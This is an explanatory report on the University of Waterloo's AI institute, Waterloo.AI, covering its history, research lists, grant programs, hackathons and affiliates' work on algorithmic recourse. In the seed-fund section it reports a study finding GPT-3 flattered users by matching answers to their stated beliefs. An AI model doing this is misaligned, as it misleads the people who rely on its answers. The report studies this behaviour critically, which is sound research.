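# Waterloo.AI's research themes and its work on the ethics and societal impact of AI

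## What is Waterloo.AI, and which research areas does it list?

Waterloo.AI, the Waterloo Data and Artificial Intelligence Institute, is the hub for research in artificial intelligence (AI) and data science at the University of Waterloo in Ontario, Canada. It connects professors across the university with one another and with companies that want research done, and it runs short courses, public events and small grant competitions. The institute is more of a network than a laboratory because its member professors work for academic departments.

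### From the launch to the present leadership

The University of Waterloo (2018) announced the opening of Waterloo.AI on April 6, 2018, under the name Waterloo Artificial Intelligence Institute. It was a joint venture of the Faculties of Engineering and Mathematics, and each supplied a co-director: Fakhri Karray, a professor of electrical and computer engineering, and Peter van Beek, a professor of computer science. The two faculties, the provost's office and private industry supported the institute, according to its own account, *Our History*. The University of Waterloo named ten sponsors at the launch, including General Motors Canada, Huawei, the grocer Loblaw, Shopify and Borealis AI, the research arm of the Royal Bank of Canada.

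The founders presented the institute mainly as a service to the economy. In *Waterloo Artificial Intelligence Institute unveiled at UW*, a report from Communitech, the region's technology-business hub, Karray compared it to a broker between companies with problems and academics with methods. Karray also distinguished it from the Vector Institute, an AI research centre that had opened in Toronto the year before. Vector was strong in machine learning, in which programs learn patterns from data, while Waterloo would also cover neighbouring fields such as expert systems and game theory. Caldwell's *New institute set to make Waterloo AI research 'shine'* reports that Navdeep Bains, then Canada's innovation minister, called the venture "an economic opportunity". The launch material addressed social benefit mostly by listing sectors where AI might help, including health care and environmental protection.

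Karray and van Beek finished their terms in spring 2021. Jimmy Lin, a computer scientist, and Vijay Ganesh, from electrical and computer engineering, took over and widened the institute's scope to include data science, which covers how people collect, combine, analyse and display data. The university also formally recognized Waterloo.AI as a university-level institute.

*The Waterloo AI Institute* (2021) gives reasons for this turn that have more to do with ethics than anything in the launch material. It lists public failures of AI: image recognition that mislabelled people, chatbots that produced misogynistic abuse, racist risk-assessment algorithms, self-driving car crashes, and deliberate attacks on AI systems. It traces all of them, at least in part, to problems with data, and concludes that AI needs data science. This is a technical diagnosis of what many people would call ethical failures.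 It fits a face-recognition system trained on too few kinds of faces, but is less useful for deciding whether a court should use a risk score at all.

The outgoing co-directors said in the same article that AI for social good, which means using AI on problems such as illness, disability or displacement, had been "a pillar of the Institute's vision". The institute had spent "millions of dollars" with 21 industry partners on more than 50 research projects and initiatives, but it gave no separate figure for social good.

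Ganesh left for Georgia Tech in summer 2023, and Stephen Smith, an electrical and computer engineering professor who works on autonomous systems, became co-director. Smith now seems to lead alone, since his title is "the Director of Waterloo.AI" in University of Waterloo's *Donor powers graduate research in embodied AI research* (August 2026) and he is also listed as director on his department profile, University of Waterloo's *Stephen L. Smith*. *Our History* still ends with the 2023 co-directorship and gives no date for the change. Jun Liu, a professor of applied mathematics, is the associate director, according to the institute's profile page *Jun Liu*.

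### How a hub of affiliates works

The institute opened with almost 100 faculty members. By June 2021 it had over 200, along with 450 graduate students and research scientists. The newest figure, in *Our History*, is "over 300+ professors and their research associates" from more than 35 departments and schools. This figure is a little hard to compare with the earlier ones because it may include the associates, and in *For Industry* the institute still tells companies that it can reach ">200 researchers". Either way, membership has at least doubled since the launch.

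These members are affiliates, Waterloo professors who have joined the institute while a department employs them and they run their own research programs. Joining starts with a membership form, as the institute explains in *For Faculty*. The mathematician Jagannath, a typical case, has a post in the Department of Statistics and Actuarial Science, cross-appointments in applied mathematics and computer science, and a Canada Research Chair, a federally funded research post. Jagannath is also an affiliate of both Waterloo.AI and the Perimeter Institute, a centre for theoretical physics.

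The University of Waterloo's *Contacts*, the institute's directory of affiliates, lists many computer scientists and roboticists, but also philosophers, economists, public health researchers, an anthropologist and a professor of French, as well as some adjunct and emeritus professors. The number of affiliates is therefore a fair measure of how widely the institute has drawn interest across campus, but not of how much AI research it carries out itself.

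The institute itself mostly brokers research, which it calls a "pull" strategy because the problems come from outside. Institute staff help a company turn a business problem into a research question, then send it to the affiliates as a competitive call for proposals, along with the budget the company has committed. Professors have two to three weeks to reply with a method, a timeline, a budget and the number of graduate students they would need. The institute and the company then read the proposals together and choose the ones that best suit the company's objectives. The company is also expected to supply data and people who know the problem. The institute also runs "reverse co-op" courses, in which working professionals come to campus for three to four days to learn about AI, and holds a partners' meeting each fall. The number of places a partner gets at each depends on its partnership level.

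Funding amounts vary considerably. The chemical company BASF signed a three-year, $2.96 million agreement with Waterloo.AI, the higher-education news service Academica reported in *Waterloo.AI, BASF sign $2.96M collaboration to advance AI applications*. The Tang Family Foundation gave $500,000 in 2026 for graduate scholarships in embodied AI, meaning AI that senses and acts in the physical world. The institute's own Nexus seed fund gives $20,000 to a team.

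This arrangement matters for the ethics of AI because companies choose the research questions in the brokered stream. A bank or an insurer may well pay for a model whose decisions can be explained. It has less reason to pay for research on whether to automate those decisions, or on harms to people who are not its customers. That research needs funding from elsewhere, such as the institute's seed fund, a donor, or a public research council.

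### The two lists of research areas

The institute groups its research into eleven *Technical Research Domains*, which cover methods, and eight *Application Areas*, where those methods can be used. The table lists them alongside the areas that the university and Caldwell named in April 2018.

| | April 2018 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Methods** | Statistical learning; deep learning; game theory; data science | Robotics & Autonomous Systems; Machine Learning & Deep Learning; Multiagent Systems; Natural Language Processing; Optimization & Decision Systems; Data Mining & Analytics; Computer Vision & Image Processing; AI Infrastructure & Systems; Generative AI; Human-Computer Interaction; Responsible AI & Ethics |
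| **Applications** | Health care; environmental protection; supply chain; urban planning; manufacturing; finance; autonomous vehicles and systems; human-machine interaction | Healthcare & Medical; Sustainability & Environment; Manufacturing & Industrial AI; Social Good & Public Policy; Cybersecurity & Privacy; AI in Education & Training; Big Data & Data Science; Business & Operations AI |

Much of the difference between the 2018 list and the current one is regrouping. Autonomous systems and human-machine interaction were listed as applications in 2018 and are now technical domains, and urban planning no longer has its own entry. "Generative AI", the branch that produces text and images, reflects how the field has developed since the launch. But "Responsible AI & Ethics" and "Social Good & Public Policy" have no counterpart in 2018. The closest the launch came was a promise that the institute's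 applied work would be "scalable, secure and transparent", which treats transparency as a quality of a good product. The 2018 announcement introduced its research fields with the word "including", so the list may have been incomplete. The absence of ethics is therefore evidence of what the university chose to advertise, and individual professors may already have worked on it.

The institute has not published a date for the addition, which came between April 2018 and 2026. On the current page, the hidden text description of the icon for "AI Infrastructure & Systems" is "AI Infrastructure & Ethics Icon". Perhaps ethics first shared an entry with infrastructure and got its own later, but the description could also be a mistake by whoever built the page.

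Both lists fit within an older division between foundational and applied AI. Foundational AI is work on the methods themselves, such as designing new learning algorithms. Applied AI, which the institute called "operational AI" in 2018, adapts methods to particular problems, often with the aim of building small systems that need little computing power and can run without a connection to a data centre. The technical domains correspond to foundational AI and the application areas to applied AI, but only roughly, since a roboticist may do both in one project.

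The university's Global Futures scheme has five strategic themes: economic, technological, societal, sustainable and health. *Our Research* commits the institute to all five and places both foundational and applied AI under Technological Futures. It does not assign the nineteen individual entries to themes. Some matches are obvious, such as "Healthcare & Medical" with Health Futures or "Sustainability & Environment" with Sustainable Futures. "Responsible AI & Ethics" could fit either Technological Futures, where the text mentions a call for responsible technology development, or Societal Futures, where the text lists polarization, disinformation and declining trust in democratic institutions as issues for researchers to consider. The themes are broad enough that almost any AI project would fit one of them, so a stated "alignment" with Global Futures gives limited information about a project.

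Neither list defines its entries. The institute seems to use them mainly to tag people. It files Liu, for example, under "Optimization & Decision Systems", "Robotics & Autonomous Systems", "Big Data & Data Science" and "AI in Education & Training". An entry therefore shows that the institute recognizes a field and can classify affiliates who work in it, but not that the field has a budget or a program.

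### What the labels cover in practice

In health, doctoral student Atusa Ghorbani Siavashani is working on exoskeletons, wearable robots that could help people with impaired mobility. John McPhee, a professor in systems design engineering, and Arash Arami, an affiliate and professor in mechanical and mechatronics engineering, jointly supervise the work. Ghorbani Siavashani is one of the first eight students to receive a $15,000 scholarship from the Tang gift. The group showed its algorithms running on robots and other physical systems at a demonstration day, but the university's announcement doesn't include performance measurements.

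In the same announcement, Smith describes what is changing in autonomous systems. A robot clearing a kitchen needs the information that a mug is fragile, is best gripped by the handle and probably belongs in a cupboard. Engineers once had to enter such information by hand for every object and every room. A large language model, a system trained on large amounts of text, can now supply this general knowledge, while cameras and other sensors detect what is in front of the robot and motors carry out the action. Other affiliates study autonomy mathematically. Liu and David Del Rey Fernández work on AI and the control of systems that change over time, such as aircraft, robots and power grids, according to the University of Waterloo's *Message from the Associate Dean of AI*. A controller repeatedly measures the state of a system, compares it with the state the operator wants and computes a correction.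 If a learned model does part of the computing, engineers need some assurance that the corrections will stay sensible in conditions that were not part of its training.

Machine learning theory is less closely tied to products. Jagannath's federal chair is in the mathematical foundations of data science, a field concerned with why learning methods succeed or fail and how much data they need. A recent project by Yuntian Deng, a computer scientist in the affiliates' directory, is far more applied. Deng noticed that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, writes in a dense and distinctive style when it works as a coding agent, and he built a translator to help readers follow it. The tool has had over a million views on X.

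### Whose work it is

The same professor can appear under the institute's name one week and a faculty's the next, so credit needs a rule, and the one used from here on has three classes:

- **(a) Institute work:** Waterloo.AI funds it or runs it.
- **(b) Affiliates' work:** a member of the institute does it with other money.
- **(c) University work:** another part of Waterloo runs it, even if some affiliates take part.

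The seed fund and the institute's AI for Good grants belong in class (a). The projects it brokers for companies also belong there because the institute runs the competition, although the company pays and helps to choose.

Confusion is most likely over class (b). In August 2025 the institute celebrated two new research chairs under the headline *Waterloo.AI Faculty named Val O’Donovan chair holders in trustworthy and adaptive AI* (2025), but the chairs are an initiative of the Faculty of Engineering, as University of Waterloo's *New O’Donovan Chairs to lead AI research in trust and safety* (2025) shows. An example of class (c) is University of Waterloo's *AI and Society*, in which the AI group of the university's computer science school presents a research vision that combines basic science with its ethical and social implications.

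Some cases involve both (a) and (b). Ghorbani Siavashani's scholarship came through the institute, so it counts as (a). The exoskeleton research belongs to the student and the two supervisors, so it counts as (b).

### Responsible AI, social good and the safety of advanced AI

Three further terms are easy to confuse, and the institute's lists name only two of them. Responsible AI means building and using AI with attention to fairness, privacy, transparency, accountability and social effects. For example, Lai-Tze Fan, an affiliate who studies racial and gender bias in AI, aims to produce toolkits for designing more equitable AI assistants and resources for racially diverse face recognition, with funding from outside the institute, according to the Canada Foundation for Innovation's *Ethical AI*. AI for social good is defined by its purpose. The institute held a one-day hackathon on AI tools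 for newcomers and refugees, especially Rohingya people with limited or no literacy, with the local refugee-support organization Reception House Waterloo Region and the university's Future of Work Institute, according to the University of Waterloo. Research on the safety of advanced AI aims to prevent serious harm from highly capable general-purpose systems, whether through misuse, goals that differ from what people intended, or loss of human control. The University of Waterloo advertised a public discussion, scheduled for October 29, 2026, of the risks of increasingly autonomous AI agents and the safeguards against them. The planned speakers were from the Faculty of Mathematics, the Balsillie School of International Affairs and a regional AI coalition. The notice did not mention Waterloo.AI, so the event falls in class (c), and it was a public talk rather than research.

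A single system can do well on one of the three and badly on another. A translation app for refugees has a good purpose but may still leak their data. A hiring program may treat applicants fairly without serving a charitable purpose. An AI agent could pass every test of bias and privacy and still, given a goal and internet access, do damage its operators never wanted. Preventing such damage is partly a problem of alignment, which means making a system pursue what its designers or users intend, and partly one of AI governance, meaning the laws, standards, institutions and agreements that steer how people build and use AI. Trustworthy AI, a term Waterloo's engineers often use, overlaps with all of this. It covers technical work to make a system's outputs reliable, explainable, robust and open to correction. Such work may help with a medical classifier or a powerful autonomous agent, depending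 on which system the researchers study.

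## What has the institute funded or organized as ethical or socially beneficial AI?

Waterloo.AI has run two grant programs with a social or ethical element: a partnership with Microsoft, begun in 2019, and its own Nexus of Data & AI Seed Fund, begun in 2024. It has also hosted or supported hackathons, a workshop for schools, a public panel and an online course. Most of the projects it has named apply AI to a worthwhile problem, often in health. Only two, both from the seed fund, study ethical questions about AI itself.

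### Microsoft's AI for Good grants

In June 2019 Microsoft agreed to give US$270,000 to eight Waterloo projects, or about US$34,000 each, through its US$115 million AI for Good program, according to IT World Canada's *Microsoft announces AI for Good funding for University of Waterloo*. The funding was for one year and could be extended if the projects went well. The institute called for proposals, each with an operational summary and a budget, and received about 35. Its researchers assessed which were viable before the institute presented them to Microsoft. Professors therefore had more say over the research questions in these projects than in the institute's brokered research, where a company brings the problem.

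In *Microsoft partners with the University of Waterloo's Artificial Intelligence Institute*, Microsoft Canada's president, Peesker, named four of the eight topics: helping autistic people recognize emotions, making climate projections, detecting falls among the elderly, and managing wildfires and other disasters. Peesker also wrote that Microsoft chose Waterloo partly because the institute agreed that AI needs "strong ethical principles", changes in the law, and training for new skills. Neither account of the launch mentions an ethical condition on the grants.

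The University of Waterloo (2020) announced nine more projects in July 2020. The partnership used Microsoft's five "pillars": AI for Earth, Health, Accessibility, Humanitarian Action and Cultural Heritage. The new research included predicting heart failure, and explaining and predicting homelessness. Researchers received money and use of Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service. The university gave no funding total or end date for this second round, and it is unclear whether the partnership continued afterward.

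Alex Wong, a professor of systems design engineering, led the autism project, which probably resulted in the paper *AEGIS* (Lee and Wong, 2020). *AEGIS* describes a system that labels the facial expressions of people around the user. Lee and Wong thank Microsoft for its support but don't name the grant, so the paper's connection to the project isn't certain.

The user points a phone or tablet at the people in a conversation. The software finds a face, crops the image and shrinks it to 48 by 48 pixels. Because an expression builds, peaks and fades, and a single frame is easy to classify mainly at the peak, the software stacks several successive frames. A neural network assigns the stack to one of seven classes: anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness, surprise or neutral. A matching emoji appears above the person's head on the screen. The system runs at roughly 25 frames per second, fast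 enough for a live conversation.

Lee and Wong had not yet tested whether autistic people benefit from AEGIS. They were optimistic because participants in an earlier study of other assistive software improved their scores for recognizing emotions in video clips of faces by about 19% on average. AEGIS might do as well, but those participants practised with training software, while AEGIS supplies the answer during the conversation, so a user could come to rely on the emoji without getting better at reading faces.

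### The Nexus seed fund

The institute launched its seed fund after an event called Nexus in May 2024. It gave $20,000 to each of seven teams from different disciplines, $140,000 in all, to start research and prepare bids for larger grants. The table lists the projects and their early progress, as reported in the University of Waterloo's *Advancing Interdisciplinary Research*.

| Project | Leads | Field | Progress several months in |
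|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data for drug discovery | Helen Chen, Yaoliang Yu, Anita Layton | Health | Two models that generate artificial data on how the body handles drugs, where real data are sparse; further research funding won |
| Explainable AI for cancer immunotherapy | Mohammad Kohandel, Amir-Hossein Karimi | Health | A preliminary map of causes and effects, for predicting how patients respond |
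| Quality of radiation treatment | Houra Mahmoudzadeh, Kate Larson | Health | A preliminary model using local cancer-treatment data; early findings given at a national conference |
| Wildfire spread | Mark Crowley, David Del Rey Fernández | Environment | A public prediction model; a journal paper in preparation |
| Pilot training | Jian Zhao, Ewa Niechwiej-Szwedo | Aviation | Open-source software in development that matches a pilot's gaze with simulated instrument readings |
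| Ethical and diverse facial recognition | Lai-Tze Fan, Elliot Creager | Ethics | Publications, talks and a $382,300 federal grant |
| Lies, Fictions, and LLMs | Dan Brown, Jennifer Saul | Ethics and philosophy | Conference presentations |

This grouping is a little rough, because the immunotherapy project has a medical purpose but also uses algorithmic recourse, a technique for finding what changes would make a model give a different result. Karimi's wider research on such methods belongs with the affiliates' work on trustworthy AI.

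The institute's own progress report on the program mostly lists models, presentations and funding applications. It includes no evidence yet that a clinic, fire service or flight school has used the work, though that would be a lot to expect from $20,000 after a few months. The two ethics projects received $40,000 in total, a small sum compared with the institute's agreement with BASF.

### Facial recognition, consent and Fan's lab

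Fan and Creager's project concerns the conflict between making face recognition accurate across racial groups and getting consent for the images used to train it. A system may misidentify dark-skinned people because the cameras were not optimized for them, or because its training images included too few of them. Collecting more images of underrepresented groups could reduce these errors, but developers have often taken images, including pictures of children, from social media without consent. Fan told the Canada Foundation for Innovation that developers can make the technology racially diverse, then asked, "Can you do it ethically? That's not something we've fixed yet."

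*Saving Face* (2020), a paper on the ethics of auditing facial recognition, describes the same tension between privacy and representation. IBM built a dataset called Diversity in Faces from photographs on the photo-sharing site Flickr. The photographs' licences allowed public use, but neither the people who uploaded them nor the people pictured had agreed to their use in a face-recognition dataset. In a more extreme case, a startup signed a deal with Zimbabwe's government to harvest millions of citizens' faces from sources such as security cameras and a national database. Efforts to improve face recognition for the groups it serves badly may therefore take the most privacy from those same groups. Ideally, a dataset's builders would first ask everyone in it for consent, but they can't do so when they have no way to reach those people.

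The seed fund's progress report mentions "multiple publications", presentations and invited talks on ethical data practices and responsible design, but gives no titles and few details of the method. The best outline of the plan is the title of the grant that followed, "Interdisciplinary Approaches toward Responsible Facial Recognition AI". According to its subtitle, the project will produce technical, ethical and regulatory recommendations for Canadian policymakers. The University of Waterloo's *Announcing our 2025 SSHRC and NSERC grant and scholarship recipients* (2025) lists Fan as the holder of the grant, which comes from the federal Social Sciences and Humanities Research Council. Education News Canada's *More than 32 million awarded to advance University of Waterloo research* gives the amount as $382,300, about nineteen times the seed money. The team also won $7,000 from a humanities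 and social sciences endowment fund.

It is hard to judge how much credit the institute deserves for the larger grant. The fund's stated purpose was to help teams win outside money, and this team did so within about a year. But Fan was already moving in this direction. In June 2024 she announced her U&AI Lab, with facial recognition as one of its three case studies (University of Waterloo, *Dr. Lai-Tze's U&AI Lab*, 2024). The seed project is institute work, class (a), while the federal grant and the lab are an affiliate's work, class (b).

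The "U" in the lab's name refers both to users and to the unseen parts of AI. The Canada Foundation for Innovation funds the lab's computers and specialized cameras. When the foundation profiled the lab, Fan, who holds a Canada Research Chair in Technology and Social Change, had four students there, with backgrounds in sociology, legal studies, English and systems design engineering. Besides facial recognition, the lab studies language-based AI and the environmental impact of hardware. Fan asks whether giving voice assistants female names reinforces stereotypes, and whether people who swear at Alexa will be ruder to a barista who gets their order wrong. The profile includes no findings on either question. Fan also hopes to write a novel to help others disrupt inequitable AI while it is still in development.

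### Lies, fictions and language models

Brown and Saul's seed-fund project investigates how large language models understand and generate lies, fictions and assertions. Brown is a computer scientist who studies computational creativity, the attempt to make software produce work that people would call creative. Rogers reports in *Challenging the rise of hate and misinformation* that Saul, a philosopher of language, studies, among other things, how people use words to get each other to do horrible things.

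A false sentence from a chatbot could be a lie, fiction, or what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called "bullshit", a statement made without concern for whether it is true. A liar cares about the truth enough to deceive someone about it. A novelist also writes false sentences, but readers know not to take them as claims. Many philosophers think "bullshit" fits language models best, according to the University of Kent's *Learning from AI's Bullshit*. Which description is right depends partly on whether a model keeps track of what is true at all.

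Brown had already worked on a way to test this in *Assessing Language Models' Worldview for Fiction Generation* (Khatun and Brown, 2024). Khatun and Brown gave nine models 885 statements, including facts, conspiracy theories, controversies, misconceptions, stereotypes and fictions. They asked about each statement in four ways that should all get the same answer, such as asking whether it was true, or saying that the user believed it and asking whether the user was right. A fifth version reversed the user's belief, so a model with a settled view should have reversed its yes-or-no answer. They read the answers themselves because automatic methods of extracting a yes or no proved unreliable.

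No model was perfectly consistent, and only GPT-4 Turbo and zephyr-7b-alpha, a much smaller open model, came close. GPT-3's answers tended to match whatever the user believed. For example, it described affirmative action as necessary to a supporter of the policy and as unnecessary to an opponent.

In a second experiment, four of the models wrote 500-word stories in which a given false or fanciful statement was true. Every story from the fiction category had the same plot, in which unicorns, for example, do not exist until someone goes into the jungle and finds one. None of the stories began in a world where unicorns were ordinary. Khatun and Brown took this uniformity as a sign that the models lacked a worldview they could alter.

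That conclusion goes further than the evidence. GPT-3's answers are consistent with having no view of its own, but also with having a view and flattering the user anyway. The repeated plot could be a storytelling pattern learned in training. The models date from 2023 or earlier, so the results are little evidence about current ones. The paper came from a larger project on truth and lies, so it is background to the seed-fund work, not a known product of it. The institute reports conference presentations from the seed project but names no publication. The team plans to look for further funding.

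In spring 2026, Brown raised related concerns about generative AI, copyright and safety with a Canadian Senate committee, according to the University of Waterloo's *Q&A with Professor Dan Brown* (2026). A recent study he worked on, about fiction writers' experiences with generative AI, suggests paying authors an annual royalty funded by a tax on its use. The university does not link the testimony or the study to the seed fund.

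### Hackathons, schools and public education

The institute's five-hour AI & Data Science for Good Hackathon took place on March 14, 2026. The brief called for prototypes that teach everyday and job-related English through audio or video, with particular attention to Rohingya refugees and women with caregiving responsibilities (University of Waterloo, *AI & Data Science for Good Hackathon*, 2026). Newcomers to the Waterloo region can wait more than a year for English classes, which are often designed for people who can already read, and major translation tools do not support the Rohingya language.

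The University of Waterloo (2026) reported that more than 150 students took part and that a team called The Units won. Waterloo.AI was the main organizer, and MCIS Language Solutions was the sponsor. Rahima Khushi, a facilitator at the institute's partner Reception House, said it was the first time she had seen the Rohingya language "being prioritized at one of the leading universities". The university's account doesn't describe the winning tool or mention plans to use any of the prototypes.

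An earlier hackathon, in May 2024, was about wildfires. The institute hosted it with the university's Data Science Club and WAT.ai, the institute's undergraduate body, which also recruits students for roles on the ethics and societal impact of AI. The University of Waterloo reported that the winning team, one of 27, combined several AI models to predict how a fire would grow. The other three events listed in the university's *Hackathons* were a data challenge, a generative AI challenge and a contest with the AI company Cohere, all held in 2022 and 2023. None has a social purpose in its title.

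The institute's part in its other public activities varied:

- **Generative AI in schools (2024):** Waterloo.AI hosted this day-long workshop for researchers, teachers and school administrators. They discussed how AI could help pupils learn without harming academic integrity or comprehension. Jimmy Lin, then co-director, opposed blanket bans, as Education News Canada's *Waterloo is leading the way in AI education across society* (2024) reports.
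- **Artificial Intelligence and Society (2024):** Waterloo.AI supported this online course, along with the university's Cybersecurity and Privacy Institute and the TRuST Scholarly Network, a group concerned with public trust in science and technology. The economist Anindya Sen led its development. Its 11 self-paced modules, open to Waterloo students, faculty and staff, range from the basics of machine learning to health care and public trust.
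- **TRuST's public conversation on AI:** The university hosted the panel with the Perimeter Institute, and Waterloo.AI was again a supporter.

Flemming reports in *Can we really trust AI?* that, on that panel, Fan called for more accountability from developers and better regulation, while Sen wanted clear liabilities and penalties for harm from "high impact systems". The audience worried that ordinary people had no way to negotiate with the companies that use their data. The panel also discussed the extremes of dismissing AI as a generator of random patterns and attributing human-like agency and harmful intent to it.

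Activities like these are a modest share of the institute's calendar. Of ten events from 2024 to 2026 in a University of Waterloo calendar feed, four were job fairs or company sessions and five were research seminars. Only the refugee hackathon's description mentioned ethical design.

### Does "for good" mean fair or safe?

*AI for Not Bad* argues that working in a worthy field, such as health or climate, is not enough to show that a project is good. It raises the question of "which good and for whom", and argues that the downsides of AI systems have to be weighed against their benefits.

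AEGIS could help an autistic person follow a conversation, but it films everyone else in it, and Lee and Wong acknowledge that some people may be unwilling to be filmed. They also list other uses for automatic expression reading, including security and the analysis of customers' reactions. A shop could use much the same classifier to study people without their consent. If the classifier read some groups' faces less accurately than others, its users would misjudge those people more often, even if they meant to help. Similarly, a city might use a homelessness model's predictions to offer help early, but a landlord could use them to turn tenants away.

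*Artificial Intelligence and Medical Humanities* makes a harsher criticism of Microsoft's program as a whole. It accepts that an app such as Seeing AI, which describes people and their emotions to blind users, may have practical benefits, but argues that such apps also provide cover for the companies that make them. This criticism may be fair to Microsoft, but it doesn't show that anything was wrong with the projects at Waterloo.

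Defenders of such projects can reply that a good purpose often leads to better design. *Becoming Good at AI for Good* (Kshirsagar, Gholami and colleagues, 2021), written mostly from inside Microsoft's program, insists that developers work with partners who already know the field. The refugee hackathon had such a partner in Reception House. Its brief required prototypes to be "culturally sensitive and ethically inclusive", and "social impact & ethical awareness" was one of four judging criteria. The emphasis on speech over text was also a matter of fairness, since a text-based tool would have excluded the people it was for.

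So the reply is somewhat convincing, but it depends on what the organizers ask for. The hackathon's published criteria did not mention privacy, though a speaking tool may well record refugees' voices. Five hours also left little time to check whether a prototype taught correct English. Lee and Wong proposed that people first use AEGIS at home, where everyone present is comfortable with it. That is sensible for the first users, but it doesn't settle what strangers should be able to refuse once the system moves to smartglasses.

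## What do its affiliates study under responsible and trustworthy AI?

Engineering professors Amir-Hossein Karimi and Sirisha Rambhatla do the most prominent work by affiliates in this area. Karimi studies what people can do after being rejected based on a model's output. Rambhatla builds models for medicine and aviation, and tests whether altered chatbots still refuse dangerous requests. Computer scientists at Waterloo study trust, fairness and the effects of AI on work and learning, though much of that work belongs to other parts of the university.

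### The O'Donovan chairs

On September 1, 2025, Karimi became the Val O'Donovan Chair in Trustworthy AI and Rambhatla became the Val O'Donovan Chair in Efficient, Safe, and Adaptive AI. Each receives $100,000 a year in research support for five years, and the term can be renewed for three more. The five-year total is 25 times the size of one of the institute's Nexus seed grants.

The Faculty of Engineering split its single O'Donovan chair, which dated from 2000, into two to concentrate on AI. According to the University of Waterloo, Hassan Baaj, the associate dean of research, said one chair focuses on trust and human-AI collaboration and the other on "critical real-world decision-making". The institute's article, *Waterloo.AI Faculty named Val O’Donovan chair holders in trustworthy and adaptive AI*, appeared five days before the faculty's and calls both professors "active affiliates". The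 faculty's article mentions Karimi's affiliation with the Vector Institute but not Waterloo.AI. Research under the chairs therefore belongs in class (b).

More recently, an engineering graduate gave $1 million in honour of an academic mentor to establish a professorship supporting research in trustworthy AI. The institute listed the gift in its news in November 2026, and it was probably announced in October or early November. The research will count as an affiliate's work only if the professor who takes the post joins the institute.

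### How algorithmic recourse works

Suppose a bank's model refuses someone a loan. An explanation may tell the applicant which facts counted against them. Algorithmic recourse, Karimi's best-known subject, is the search for something the applicant can do about it. In its simplest form it is a minimization problem:

*Find the action with the lowest cost to the person, such that the model approves the person after the action.*

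The action also has to be feasible. Nobody can get younger or change their birthplace. A person can change their bank balance directly, but can change their credit score only through other things, such as savings.

Earlier methods found the most similar applicant the model would approve and listed the differences as changes for the rejected applicant to make. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, objected that this advice assumes people can change one fact about themselves without affecting the others. They proposed searching over actions in a causal model, a set of equations for how each fact about a person depends on the others.

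In their example, a bank approves a loan if salary + 5 × savings is at least $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and savings of $25,000 scores $200,000, which is $25,000 too low. The applicant has several ways to close the gap:

| Action | Salary | Savings | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $75,000 | $25,000 | $200,000 |
| Earn more, with savings unchanged | $100,000 | $25,000 | $225,000 |
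| Save more, with salary unchanged | $75,000 | $30,000 | $225,000 |
| Earn more, with savings rising too | $85,000 | $28,000 | $225,000 |

The last row depends on a causal assumption, that people in this world save 30% of their salary, plus or minus some personal amount. The calculation has three steps:

1. **Work out the personal amount.** Thirty percent of $75,000 is $22,500, so this applicant has $2,500 more than the rule alone would give.
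2. **Apply the action.** Set the salary to $85,000.
3. **Recalculate everything that depends on it.** Savings become 0.3 × $85,000 + $2,500, or $28,000.

Each extra dollar of salary therefore adds $2.50 to the score, with $1 coming directly and $1.50 through savings. A $10,000 raise is enough, whereas the older method would put the required raise at $25,000.

Whether the raise is also better than saving another $5,000 depends on how one measures the difficulty of each change. Karimi and colleagues divided each change by the feature's range, and by that measure the extra savings are about twice as hard to achieve as the raise. An applicant whose relatives could contribute money might find the savings easier.

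Ignoring causes can also produce advice that fails. A model might recommend that rice farmers move their paddy uphill to improve the yield. But if the air cools by about 1°C for every 100 metres climbed, the move also lowers the temperature, and the yield may not improve as predicted.

Karimi and colleagues also tried the method on a German credit dataset. For 50 people whom the model had rejected, the older approach recommended actions that required 39% more effort on average with one type of predictor and 65% more with another. For one 32-year-old man, its recommendation amounted to waiting six years, while the causal method's was to apply the following year for a loan $800 smaller. The effort was calculated with a formula, though, and nobody asked the applicants which option they would find easier.

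### What if nobody knows the causes?

The main objection is that a bank rarely has the right causal model. If the applicant in the example gets the $10,000 raise and spends all of it on rent, the score reaches only $210,000 and the bank refuses again. Karimi and colleagues conceded this in the 2020 paper, but replied that the older methods also make a causal assumption, that nothing affects anything else. This is a fair defense against the older methods, but an applicant could still spend a year following advice that doesn't work.

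A better approach is to build the uncertainty into the advice. *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge*, by Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues, does this probabilistically, replacing a single exact equation with a range of plausible ones. When an action's effect is less certain, the method can require the expected score to exceed the bank's threshold by a wider margin. This helps if the bank knows that salary affects savings but is unsure by how much, though not if it is unsure which of two things causes the other.

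*Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity* (Li, Sinnott and colleagues, 2026) examines how to advise people when it's unclear which factors cause which. Its co-authors include Karimi and Mohammad Kohandel, who also work together on the institute's immunotherapy project. In one example, a mortgage applicant's savings and debt are related, but the data can't show whether savings reduce debt or debt prevents saving. The easiest action under each assumption fails under the other. Changing both savings and debt directly takes slightly more effort, but it works under either assumption because it doesn't rely on one to change the other.

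The method starts with a list of causal graphs (diagrams of what affects what) that all fit the same data. It fits equations to each graph, searches for an action that takes little effort, and checks that action against every graph using newly simulated data. The strict version accepts an action only if it passes under all the graphs, while a relaxed version requires it to pass under a chosen share of them.

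With three variables, the strict version found advice for about 91% of people, and about 99% of that advice worked in the simulation that generated the data. With 20 variables, it found advice for only 341 of 1,000 people, and the advice worked for 251. The relaxed version, which required an action to work under 80% of the graphs, found advice for 436 people, but the advice worked for only 184. All 436 recommendations had passed the method's own final check. The relaxed rule allowed an action to fail under four of the 20 graphs, and the true graph could be one of those four.

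The strict version is therefore better when following bad advice does a lot of harm, since a person who gets no advice may lose less than one who spends a year on advice that fails. But it can leave almost everyone without help. In a partly simulated loan problem where applicants could not change their savings directly, the strict version produced advice for 19 of 1,000 people when the advice had to satisfy eight graphs. Requiring it to satisfy only half the graphs raised that to 202.

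Li and colleagues tested the method only on simulated and partly simulated data because they needed to know the true causes to count its successes. They also assumed that the list of graphs was available and that no hidden factor affected several variables at once. The objection therefore still applies to real lenders, although the method gives them a way to say how far a recommendation depends on guesswork.

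*The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), which has no Waterloo authors, raises a different problem: advice can change the model's prediction without changing the person's ability to repay. Someone might open dummy credit card accounts to improve a credit score. If enough people do this, the model becomes less accurate, the lender retrains it, and the advice stops working. In the salary example, a raise probably makes repayment easier, but $5,000 borrowed from family and left in the bank may not.

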